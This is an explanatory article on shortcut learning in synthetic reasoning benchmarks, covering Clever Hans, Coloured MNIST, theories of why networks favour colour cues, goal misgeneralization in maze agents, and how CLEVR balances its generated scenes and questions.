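# Shortcut learning in synthetic reasoning benchmarks: colour and digit cues, and how far dataset balancing removes them

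## What counts as a shortcut, and how a correlated attribute gives away the answer

A synthetic reasoning benchmark tests machine-learning models on problems created by a computer program, the generator. The generator places coloured shapes in a scene, fills in a grid or tints a digit, and works out the correct answer. Researchers use these benchmarks to test whether a model can make a particular kind of inference, such as counting, comparing two objects or continuing a pattern. The results can be misleading when some easier feature of the problem, often a colour, is correlated with the correct answer, because a model can then answer from that feature alone. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

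Generated problems are useful because researchers can control what is in them. When a model fails on a question about a photograph, it is hard to tell whether it misread the picture, reasoned badly or lacked some piece of common knowledge. To separate these causes, Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) built *CLEVR*, a dataset of questions about rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders. A program chose the colour, shape, size and material of every object (its attributes), so the designers know the steps that lead from the picture to the answer, which are the intended inference. They can also look up everything else in the picture, including anything that happens to correlate with the answer. Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues (2021) used the same control in *DiagViB-6* to plant such correlations on purpose. Their generator draws one object per image and sets its position, hue, lightness,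 scale, shape and texture independently, which gives 54,000 combinations. The experimenter decides how strongly one attribute predicts another.

CLEVR is named after Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof at exhibitions across Germany in the early 1900s. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching the questioner, whose face and posture tensed as the taps neared the right number and relaxed when they reached it. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he couldn't.

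Hans answered correctly, so counting his correct answers could not have shown that he was relying on a cue. Pfungst showed it by asking the same questions with the cue removed. Here, a cue is any feature of the input that predicts the answer, whether or not it belongs to the intended inference. Most methods for detecting shortcuts in benchmarks use some version of Pfungst's test.

### A rule that works until the data change

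*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding test conditions. Much later work starts from this definition. A decision rule is anything that turns an input into an answer. Only some possible rules fit the training data, and only some of those also fit new data of the same kind. Fewer still, including the rule the designers intended, also work on data that differ systematically from the training data. Shortcuts are the rules that fail only at this last step.

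Their toy example is a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are at the top left or bottom right. A small fully connected network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to go by location. At least three rules fit the training pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A network cannot determine from those pictures alone which rule people intended. Which shortcuts a network can take also depends on its architecture, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have taken this one.

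A normal test catches ordinary errors but not shortcuts. A rule that answers "star" whenever it finds a white pixel already fails on the training data, and a rule that has merely overfitted fails on fresh pictures of the same kind. A shortcut passes on both, and when it does fail, its mistakes tend to match the answer that goes with the cue. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) measures this tendency in robots that are supposed to follow verbal instructions. The tests re-pair instructions and visual cues so that the two conflict, and the "shortcut rate" is the share of all such episodes in which the robot attempts the task that goes with the cue. A robot that fumbles the instructed task has failed without taking a shortcut. On a yes/no task the distinction is harder to draw, because any wrong answer on a conflicting item is automatically the cue's answer. Shortcuts then have to be detected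 by comparing the error rate on conflicting items with the error rate on the rest.

Memorised test items, like shortcuts, produce high scores that mean little. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents an extreme case, Baidu's language model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. Given one problem from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, the model answered it and then wrote out the next problems in the test set, in order, with their reference solutions. None of that text was in its input. Over repeated runs it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval in this way, and its score on the benchmark fell from 100% to 3.66% once the researchers gave no credit for the leaked items. A synthetic benchmark is well protected against memorisation because its generator can easily produce new problems, but a shortcut still works on those problems because the generator puts the same cue into them.

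Some cases are less clear. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) compares a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of some type with one that has seen ten thousand. The first model may still have to work through the next problem step by step, while the second may only need to complete a familiar pattern. Whether completing the pattern counts as a shortcut depends on how well it works when the problems change.

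Finally, a rule can differ from the one the designers intended and still be correct. For example, a model could count the red objects in a scene by counting all the objects and subtracting those that are not red. The designers had different steps in mind, but this method works on every scene. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats a cue as spurious or relevant depending on the task. The water behind a bird is a spurious cue if the task is to sort waterbirds from landbirds by anatomy, but it is the relevant feature, and anatomy the spurious one, if the task is to sort them by habitat. As a workable test, then, a rule is a shortcut if some change to the data breaks it but leaves the intended inference valid.

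Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) observe in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that the field has no unified formal definition of a shortcut, and they list three approaches. One defines shortcuts by their failure when the data shift, another by the lack of a causal link between feature and label, and the third by how easily tiny adversarial changes to the input disrupt the feature. The first definition is the most useful for generated benchmarks, because the generator can produce the shift on demand.

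A recent attempt shows how easily a neat definition can miss the cases of interest. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), the input has a core part and a spurious part. During training the spurious part carries information about the answer y that the core part lacks, and in deployment it carries none:

p_train(y | core, spurious) ≠ p_train(y | core)

p_deploy(y | core, spurious) = p_deploy(y | core)

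A predictor that relies on the spurious part has learned a shortcut. In most synthetic reasoning benchmarks, the intended inference always yields the right answer, so the core part completely determines y. The spurious part then adds no further information about y, and the first condition cannot hold, however well colour predicts the answer on its own. The first condition can hold if the labels contain random errors and the colours follow the labels, errors included. But a test that reverses the colours then breaks the second condition, because a consistently reversed colour still gives information about those errors.

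Li and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing two features directly. For pairs of images, they take how often the model gives both the same answer and subtract how often the two share a label. Suppose the label depends only on the digit, but the model uses only colour. For pairs with the same class of digit and different colours, the model's answers always differ and the labels always agree, so the result is 0 − 1 = −1. For pairs with the same colour and different classes of digit, it is 1 − 0 = +1. The shortcut bias is half the difference between the two results, here (1 − (−1))/2 = 1, the maximum. A model that uses only the digit gets zero on both kinds of pair, so its bias is zero.

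### The arithmetic of a 90% cue

Take a task with two equally common answers, yes and no, about objects that are either red or blue. In the training data the object is red in 90% of the "yes" items and blue in 90% of the "no" items. Then p(yes | red) = 0.9 and p(no | blue) = 0.9, and half the objects are red. A rule that answers "yes" to red and "no" to blue, without looking at anything else, has an accuracy of

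p(red) × p(yes | red) + p(blue) × p(no | blue) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9.

The rule is the same across tests, so the score changes only because the conditional probabilities do. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a learner that makes the intended inference but gets one item in ten wrong.

| Test data | p(yes given red) and p(no given blue) | Colour-only rule | Intended inference with 10% slips |
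|---|---|---|---|
| Same pattern as training | 0.9 | 90% | 90% |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 50% | 90% |
| Reversed | 0.1 | 10% | 90% |

The top row is the in-distribution test, made by setting aside a random part of the data before training. The other rows are shifted, or out-of-distribution, tests. The in-distribution test does not distinguish the two learners, because both get 900 of every 1,000 items right. Colour agrees with the answer in 900 of those items and conflicts with it in 100. The colour-only rule gets all of the 900 right and none of the 100, while the learner that reasons gets 810 of the 900 and 90 of the 100. If the learner that reasons got 15% of items wrong instead of 10%, anyone choosing by held-out score would pick the colour rule.

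The same thing happens outside toy examples. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), validation and test splits often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so a model that relies on them can score highly in both model selection and the final evaluation. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) attributes part of the problem to shuffling data. The original NIST handwritten digits came from different writers working under different conditions. The makers of MNIST, the popular version, mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would resemble each other. Such shuffling discards the record of which associations held for one source but not another, information needed to distinguish stable associations from accidental ones.

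Held-out data can still reveal a shortcut, but only if someone suspects the right cue. Someone who suspects colour can split the 1,000 items by whether colour agrees with the answer. The colour-only rule scores 100% on the items where it agrees and 0% on the rest. But if the cue matches the answer in every item, as location did for the stars and moons, sorting can't reveal the shortcut because there are no items where they disagree.

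If a learner scores a on the items where colour agrees with the answer and b on those where it conflicts, its held-out score is 0.9a + 0.1b. A held-out score of 97% means that b is at least 70%, so the learner must be using something besides colour. But its score on reversed data, 0.1a + 0.9b, could still drop to 73%.

The reversed test gives a clearer diagnosis than the balanced one. On a two-answer task, a model that scores 50% on balanced data could be following a colour rule, or it could have learned nothing and be guessing. A score of 10% on reversed data is far below guessing, and a model has to follow the cue quite consistently to score that low.

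### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built a small dataset around this reversal, and it has become a standard demonstration. It starts from MNIST's greyscale digits and goes through three steps:

1. Each image gets a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. The generator flips that label with probability 0.25, and the result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
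3. The generator picks a colour to match the final label, but flips the choice with a probability that depends on the environment, meaning the batch of data the image belongs to. The probability is 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. The digit then appears in red or green accordingly.

The digit's shape therefore agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Colour is the better predictor during training, and because it is assigned from the label after the flip, it carries information about the label noise that shape does not.

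The table gives the accuracies that Arjovsky and colleagues report, averaged over ten runs. It also gives the score that a pure colour rule would get, calculated with the two training environments weighted equally.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
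| Best possible digit-only rule | 75% | 75% |
| Colour-only rule (calculated) | 85% | 10% |

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, adjusts the network to minimise its average error over the pooled training data. The resulting network behaves much like the colour rule. Its training accuracy is a couple of points above 85%, probably because it memorised individual images, and its test accuracy is seven points above 10%, which suggests that the digit has a small influence. The same kind of network reaches 73% when the colour is removed, so the digits were not too hard for it. Arjovsky and colleagues propose invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features on which the same classifier is the best choice in each training environment. Colour fails that requirement because its reliability differs between the two environments. The method requires a record of which environment each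 image came from, and shuffling the data together destroys that information.

Because of the label noise in Coloured MNIST, no rule based on the digit alone can be expected to score above 75%. A training score of 87% is therefore a warning sign, and a better-behaved model has to score lower on the training data, which is unusual for a benchmark. Ordinary training met its objective by relying on colour, the more reliable signal in the training data. The experiment shows that a model will follow a cue that predicts the label better than the intended feature does. It cannot show whether a model favours colour because colour is easier to learn, since colour is also more reliable here.

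Later results on the same data suggest that the choice of validation data matters a great deal. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) compares a new method with fourteen established ones under DomainBed, a common protocol for testing models on unfamiliar data. The protocol leaves out each environment in turn, trains on the other two, and picks the settings that do best on validation data from the training environments. With the reversed environment left out, all fourteen methods scored between 9.8% and 10.5%, almost exactly the colour-only score. Invariant risk minimisation scored 10.2%. The network differed from the original one, so the two figures for that method are not strictly comparable, but the selection rule probably explains the low score, because choosing settings on validation data in which colour predicts the label favours models that rely on colour. The new method reached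 76.0% under the same rule, about the most a digit-only predictor could score. It had no such advantage on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where its average of 84.6% was slightly below that of ordinary training.

In the same comparison, when the environment with 80% agreement is left out, the training data combine the environments with 90% and 10% agreement. If the two are of equal size, colour agrees with the label in half of the pooled images and so doesn't predict it. Ordinary training then scored 72.9%. When the 90% environment is left out instead, the pooled agreement is 45%, and ordinary training scored 71.7%. Both scores are close to that of the greyscale network. Dataset designers use "balancing" to mean choosing or adding examples so that a cue no longer predicts the answer. In this simple case, with one known cue and two colours, balancing works nearly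 as well as removing colour altogether.

### Where a cue can sit

Reasoning benchmarks are rarely that simple, because they have more parts that can contain a cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes cues that come from the world, such as the water behind waterbirds, from cues that come from how the data was collected, such as a photographer's tag that appears only on pictures of one class. In a generated benchmark, every cue comes from the generator's code, usually by accident, and in principle someone can change that code.

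Shortcuts occur most obviously in the image, and the clearest example is a digit's colour. Any attribute of any object, or the object's position, can also be a shortcut.

A model can answer some questions about an image from the wording of the question alone. Johnson and colleagues give the example "What covers the ground?", which people tend to ask about pictures with snow in them. A model that has learned this correlation can answer "snow" without using the image.

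Answer options in multiple-choice benchmarks are a third source of shortcuts. Nwadike and colleagues quote a question about someone who wants to go where the people are, with "populated areas" among the options, which a solver can pick by word association alone. In visual puzzles, the options can give away the answer less obviously. If a generator makes each wrong option by altering one attribute of the right one, the right option has the most in common with the others, and a solver can find it without seeing the puzzle.

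The encoding of the input can also supply a cue, even when the puzzle itself is sound. A language model often receives a coloured grid as text, with a digit standing for each colour. Unlike the colours in the puzzle, digits have an order and can be added, so a rule about the numbers can fit the examples while having nothing to do with the colours.

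## Why learners pick up colour before the intended rule

In Coloured MNIST, colour was both easier to learn and more reliable than digit shape. Other experiments separate these advantages by making the easier cue only as reliable as the harder one, or less reliable. Networks trained from scratch often rely on the easier cue in both cases, though they do not always use colour over shape.

### Equally reliable cues

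*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) introduces WCST-ML, a test in which every cue predicts the label perfectly. It is named after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists use to see whether people can change the rule they sort cards by. Each cue has the same number of values, L, and all the cues change together in the training set. With L = 3, for example, label 1 might always go with a small red square, label 2 with a medium green ellipse and label 3 with a large blue triangle. Sorting by colour, shape or size alone then gives 100% accuracy, much as shape and location both did for the stars and moons.

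The test images mix the values. A small blue ellipse gets the answer 1 from a size rule, 2 from a shape rule and 3 from a colour rule. With K cues there are L^K combinations, and the score for cue k is the average accuracy over all of them when the value of that cue, i_k, counts as the correct answer:

acc_k = (1 / L^K) × Σ Pr[ f(X) = i_k ]

A network f that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 1/L for every other cue.

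Scimeca and colleagues ran the test on simple shapes against a black background. The cues were colour, scale, shape and orientation, each with three possible values. They trained a plain feedforward network, a residual network (whose layers have bypass connections) and a vision transformer (which compares patches of the image), each from ten random starting points. All three scored close to 100% for colour. The feedforward network and the transformer scored at chance, one third, for the other cues, while the residual network made some use of them. When they removed colour, scale became the preferred cue.

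Scimeca and colleagues argue that networks favour colour because it is the simplest cue to compute. They looked for the smallest residual network that could learn each cue with less than 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, and for orientation even 273,000 were not enough. Theoretical work suggests that simple functions take up far more of a network's parameter space than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at one of them. In support of this, Scimeca and colleagues took networks that already sorted by shape, scale or orientation, disturbed their parameters and resumed training on the ambiguous images. The larger the disturbance, the more the networks shifted to sorting by colour, whereas networks that already sorted by colour kept doing so.

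The parameter counts come from the same family of residual networks that were tested, so they are partly another measure of how easily such networks learn colour. Colour is easier to learn than shape because it can be identified from a single pixel anywhere on an object, while identifying shape takes more than one pixel.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied which attributes a network represents internally. Their Trifeature dataset has ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, with 100 versions of every combination, or 100,000 images. The shape's position and rotation are random in each version. They froze the network and trained a single linear layer, a decoder, to predict each attribute from the network's internal activations.

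Even in untrained networks, a decoder could identify colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and from ResNet-50, a deeper residual network. It was less accurate for shape and least accurate for texture, though still above chance for both. Random filters evidently preserve a good deal of information about an image, especially its colour.

Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on images in which two attributes always occurred together and each predicted the label. When colour and shape were paired, the trained AlexNet represented colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In some layers shape was harder to decode than before training, although it predicted every label. When shape and texture were paired, the network represented shape better, and texture became harder to decode in one layer than before training. The order of preference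 was the same in ResNet-50 and in the untrained networks. Hermann and Lampinen therefore suggest examining an untrained network to predict, with little compute, which features it will use after training.

Decoding shows what information a network's activations contain, but the network's answers may not depend on that information. Scimeca and colleagues test the answers directly with mixed images, and their results for colour agree with those from decoding.

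Imperfect correlations had less effect in Trifeature. In another experiment, one attribute gave the label exactly, and a second matched it with a probability between 0.1 (no correlation) and 0.9. The second attribute was easier to decode than in the untrained network only when the probability reached 0.9, and then only slightly. This suggests that a weak correlation left in a dataset may do little harm, but the result may not fully carry over to reasoning benchmarks. The attribute that gave the label in this experiment was visible in the image, whereas a reasoning benchmark usually asks for something that a network has to work out from several attributes.

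### When the less reliable cue wins

For a rule of that sort, Hermann and Lampinen used strings of 32 zeros and ones instead of images. The first 16 digits carried an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the other 16 carried a hard one that requires an exclusive-or (XOR) computation. The XOR of two bits is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match, so neither bit alone helps predict the result.

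The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the experimenters varied the easy feature's agreement from 50% to 100%. They trained a small network on 256 examples and measured its reliance on each feature with test data in which the other feature no longer predicted the label. When the easy feature was a poor predictor, the network used the hard one, so it could learn the hard feature. But at 80% agreement it already relied more on the easy feature, even though the hard one predicted the label better. The decoder could reliably recover the hard feature only from networks that were using it.

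That choice is a mistake even on data like the training data. If the two features' errors are independent, the features disagree on 26% of examples (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), and the hard feature is correct in about 69% of those.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate the two properties at work here. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the correct label in the training data, and availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. Their generator controls each one independently. It picks a label y, either −1 or +1, and then draws a shortcut feature z_s and a core feature z_c from a normal distribution with means yμ_s and yμ_c, variances of 1 and a fixed covariance. The best guess from either feature alone is its sign, so the predictivity of feature i is

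ρ_i = Pr( y = sign(z_i) ), which requires μ_i = √2 × erf⁻¹(2ρ_i − 1)

where erf is the error function. A predictivity of 0.9 needs a mean of about 1.28, and 0.85 needs about 1.04.

The generator then turns the two features into an input x of 100 numbers:

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

Here w_s and w_c are random unit vectors, and α_s and α_c are the amplifications. Doubling α_s makes the shortcut feature twice as prominent in the input but no more predictive. Availability also depends on nesting, the number of random nonlinear layers the generator passes a feature through before adding it to the input. Nesting preserves the information, but the model has to undo the layers to recover it.

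A good classifier should make some use of the shortcut feature, because it carries information. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure reliance as the alignment of the model's answers with the sign of z_s minus their alignment with the sign of z_c, and compare the model with the statistically optimal classifier:

shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

With predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85 and a covariance of 0.6, the optimal classifier weights the core feature about two and a half times as heavily as the shortcut feature.

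When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the trained networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut feature was amplified enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. With the shortcut's predictivity fixed at 0.85 and its relative amplification at 64, the bias grew with the number of layers. The bias was also larger in networks with nonlinear units than in purely linear ones, and one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

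An image version of the experiment varied object size instead of amplification. Each picture contained a circle and a square, and each object's colour encoded one of the two features. A residual network relied more on the circle's colour as the circle grew relative to the square. At a size ratio of four, it was biased towards the circle even when the square's colour was the better predictor. An object's size in pixels is therefore a kind of availability, which matters for a generator that draws objects at different scales.

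Hermann and colleagues also derived the effect mathematically for very wide two-layer networks. Linear networks show no availability bias, but networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if positive and zero otherwise, are more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product α_i μ_i. By that formula, a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 needs only about 24% more amplification to outweigh a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9. The derivation depends on several approximations, and the difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative of the measure they analyse, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

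Colour is highly available in a rendered scene because it covers the whole visible surface of an object and a network can extract it from the input with almost no computation. Recognising shape requires combining pixels, and comparing two objects requires finding both of them first.

### How an early lead holds back the intended rule

Networks also learn some features faster than others. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study the speed of learning with the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how a training step on one example changes the output on another. They treat each eigenvector of the matrix as a feature. In a very wide network trained on squared error, the error that remains along feature i after time t is

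error_i(t) = e^(−ηλ_i t) × error_i(0)

where η is the learning rate and λ_i is the eigenvalue. A feature with ten times the eigenvalue takes a tenth of the time to learn.

Lim and colleagues assume that the data form large clusters of examples that follow the cue and small clusters of exceptions. In a linear network, directions that point towards large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. Some of this lead remains after training is complete. If the cluster centres lie at right angles to each other, the weight that the trained network gives to the direction of cluster k has the size

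π_k m_k / (V + π_k m_k²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, m_k is the distance of its centre from the origin, and V is the average variance within clusters. Suppose a 90% cue gives two clusters with 45% of the data each and two with 5% each, all at distance 1. With a variance of 0.1, the weights are 0.82 for the large clusters and 0.33 for the small ones. With a variance of 0.001, they are nearly equal, at 1.00 and 0.98. The more the examples within a cluster differ from each other, the more it matters how common the cluster is. Clusters of equal size get equal weights at any variance, which is an argument for balancing.

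This is compatible with the finding that linear networks have no availability bias, because Lim and colleagues vary how common the cue is, while Hermann and colleagues vary how prominent it is in the input.

However, many reasoning questions, such as whether two objects have the same shape, have the structure of an XOR, which a linear network cannot compute. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses this harder case. Each input is a list of d values, all −1 or +1. The label is y = −x₁x₂, which is +1 when the first two values differ. The third value, x₃, equals the label with probability 1 − λ, and the rest are random noise. Here x₁ and x₂ can stand for the shapes of two objects, y for the answer to "are they different?", and x₃ for a colour that usually matches the answer. Examples in which the colour matches form the majority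 group, and the remaining share, λ, forms the minority group.

The network has one hidden layer of p ReLU neurons:

f(x) = (1/p) × Σ a_j × max(0, w_j · x)

It starts with small random weights and trains both layers by stochastic gradient descent, using a fresh batch of examples at every step. LaBonte and Muthukumar follow the weight that each neuron gives to colour and the weight it gives to the combination of x₁ and x₂ that solves the XOR. When exceptions are rare, training goes through three phases:

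1. **Alignment (phase Ia).** In some neurons, the weight on colour and the output weight a_j start with opposite signs. Within about √(log d) / (η√d) steps the signs agree in every neuron, so all of them push the answer towards colour.
2. **Growth (phase Ib).** For about (log log d) / η steps, the colour weights grow exponentially. By the end, the network gives the colour's answer on almost every input.
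3. **Suppression (phase II).** For the rest of training, the colour weights grow more slowly and the XOR weights hardly grow at all.

The network learns colour first because colour alone correlates with the label, so the first updates strengthen the colour weights. Neither x₁ nor x₂ correlates with the label on its own, so a neuron moves towards the XOR only to the extent that its random starting weights already match the right combination. Early on, both kinds of weight grow by a similar percentage at each step, but the colour weights also receive a constant update that is larger by a factor of roughly √d.

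Learning colour then suppresses learning of the XOR for two reasons. First, the loss function gives little weight to examples that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence, so once colour is enough to classify the majority group, most of the data contribute almost nothing to further updates. Second, a neuron can contribute to the XOR only if x₁ and x₂ affect whether it switches on, and a large colour weight determines this regardless of their values.

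The main theorem is that, with high probability, after about (log d) / η steps the network's accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority group and at most d^(−C) on the minority group, for some large constant C. As d grows, these approach 1 and 0, the accuracies of a rule that uses only colour. The network does not learn the XOR, even though it is trained on roughly as much data as it would need to learn it if there were no colour cue.

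The theorem requires exceptions to become vanishingly rare as d grows, with λ much smaller than 1/log d. A real benchmark has a fixed share of exceptions, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it. The analysis of the first two phases still holds for a fixed share. In a simulation with d = 100 and 10% exceptions, colour dominated and the XOR stayed suppressed throughout the run.

With more exceptions, the simulations turned out differently. Some neurons picked up the XOR after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. The growth equation for the colour weight w in the suppression phase suggests why:

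change in w ≈ η × w × (1 − λ − ψ(γ))

Here γ is the average margin with which the network follows colour, and ψ converts it to a probability. The weight on colour stops growing when ψ(γ) = 1 − λ, where the network's confidence in colour equals colour's actual reliability. If exceptions are common, the weight overshoots this point and shrinks again, and the XOR can then develop. Some neurons then compute the XOR while others still follow colour, so the network never entirely loses the cue.

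LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary. In a simplified model of a single neuron, they calculate that the XOR weight grows at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ) × log( (1 − λ)/λ )

This gives 0.40 with 10% exceptions, 0.09 with 1% and 0.014 with 0.1%. The XOR would take four to five times as long to overtake colour with 1% exceptions as with 10%, and about 30 times as long with 0.1%. If the full network behaves similarly, a model may appear to have settled on a shortcut only because training stopped too early.

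Li and colleagues come to a more optimistic conclusion about stochastic gradient descent. They treat each training example as a player in a repeated game who can pull the network towards the core feature or the shortcut, and whose payoff is the reduction in that example's own loss. The game has two stable outcomes, in which the examples either all pull towards the core feature or all pull towards the shortcut. According to their analysis, training on the full dataset at every step favours the shortcut, while the randomness of small batches favours the core feature. Their experiments on Coloured MNIST were consistent with this analysis. The network learned colour quickly and came to rely mainly on the digit only later. Smaller batches reduced the shortcut bias, and adding random noise to the images increased it.

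The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. LaBonte and Muthukumar require batches large enough to average out most of the randomness (5,000 examples in their simulations), so their training resembles training on the full dataset. Li and colleagues assume that separate subnetworks for the core feature and the shortcut already exist early in training. In the XOR simulations, these separate subnetworks appeared only when exceptions were fairly common. Small batches may therefore help a network that has already begun to learn the intended rule, but they don't guarantee that a network will begin to learn it.

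### Networks that favour shape

Training on photographs can produce the opposite preference, for shape over colour. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested Inception, an image classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, using a method from psychologists' studies of how children learn words. They showed it a new object with two others, one of the same shape and one of the same colour, and checked which it treated as more similar to the new object. Inception matched by shape in 68% of cases on photographs from a psychology laboratory, and in 97% on a set of images from the web.

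A likely reason is that colour predicts few of ImageNet's categories well, since a car, for example, can be any colour. If so, the result fits the account based on predictivity and availability, because an easy feature has little advantage if it hardly predicts the label. Pretraining may still not protect a network when colour predicts the answer in a later task. Hermann and colleagues trained networks to classify birds whose backgrounds usually matched the type of bird. Removing the background's colour or shrinking the background improved accuracy on images where the bird and background conflicted, and they saw similar effects in networks pretrained on ImageNet.

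In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks from scratch to report an object's colour, texture and shape through separate outputs, so the attributes did not compete to explain one label. They then measured how much of the variation in each network's internal activations each attribute accounted for. Colour accounted for the most in convolutional networks without bypass connections, while shape did in residual networks, although both types learned colour fastest and shape slowest.

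The attribute a network learns first is not always the one it represents most strongly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that bypass connections may favour attributes that a network has to gather from a larger area of the image, but they did not find a similar shift in simpler networks with such connections. The residual networks' preference for shape also disappeared when they changed the task. With three objects in each image, the networks had to classify one object and say whether the other two matched in colour, texture or shape. Both types of network now represented colour and texture more strongly than shape, and simple attributes more strongly than the same-or-different relations. This second task is closer to a reasoning benchmark, so the shape preference in the first task gives little reason to expect residual networks to favour shape over colour in such benchmarks.

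### Colour and shape in acting agents

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards, can also teach a network to follow the wrong cue. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in randomly generated mazes, then tested it in mazes containing a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. It still navigated well, but towards a target that matched the original in colour and not in shape.

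Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this result by training more than 1,000 agents. They found that the original comparison was flawed because shrinking the maze image for the agent made the line invisible about half of the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. They built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible and used only pure colours. Most of 100 agents trained on the yellow line still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green instead, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. These agents differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and training mazes.

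The network receives each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. If it uses red, a green line is hard or impossible for it to detect, and it goes to the gem. If it uses green, it can detect both objects and tends to choose the line. Shape may partly explain that choice, since both objects are equally bright in the green channel, although Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the behaviour mostly to colour.

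To test the explanation, they replaced the textured backgrounds with black and offered the agents a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two. How strongly an agent preferred green to red accounted for 56% of the variance in its preference for the yellow gem over the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that both colour and shape affected its choices. The result of a "colour against shape" test can therefore depend on the colours used and on the training run that produced the agent.

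The mix of training tasks also affects which cue a learner prefers. *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017) describes an agent that learns what words refer to. After learning eight shape words and eight colour words, the agent tended to assume that a new word referred to colour. It showed a notable preference for shape only after training on 20 shape words and no colour words.

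Langosco and colleagues also tested whether exceptions in the training data could stop an agent from relying on position. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right and ignored coins placed elsewhere. Moving the coin to a random position in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a maze game, they varied the target's position within a region around the upper right corner. The agent kept heading for the corner until that region was quite large, presumably because going there first is hardly penalised when the target is nearby.

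## How CLEVR balances its scenes, questions and answers

Relying on colour doesn't help a network if colour doesn't predict the answer. Johnson and colleagues therefore tried to remove predictive cues at each stage of generating CLEVR's 100,000 images and nearly one million questions. The generator creates random scenes, writes questions about them, discards questions that are easier than they look, and balances the answers to the rest.

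### Random scenes

Each CLEVR scene contains three to ten objects. The generator randomly picks each object's shape (cube, sphere or cylinder), size (one of two), material (shiny metal or matte rubber) and colour (one of eight), which gives 96 kinds of object. This removes correlations between attributes, such as the one between bananas and yellow in photographs. An object's colour gives no information about its shape, except in a version of the dataset that restricts the colours of cubes and cylinders.

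The generator also places the objects at random and slightly varies the positions of the camera and lights, so a fixed location or shade can't identify an object. No two objects may intersect, every object must be at least partly visible, and small gaps between the objects' centres make it clear which of two objects is further left. "Behind" means further along the camera's viewing direction, measured on the ground. These rules give every spatial question a single correct answer.

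Random scenes do not produce balanced answers, so the questions and answers need balancing too. An object has a 1 in 24 chance of being a red cube, so 77% of scenes with six objects contain no red cube. If the generator asked whether random combinations of colour and shape were present, the answer would usually be "no", and a model could score well without using the image.

### From a scene to an answer

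The generator stores each scene as a scene graph, which lists every object's attributes, position and spatial relations to the other objects. It stores each question as a functional program, a series of simple operations that gives the answer when run on the scene graph.

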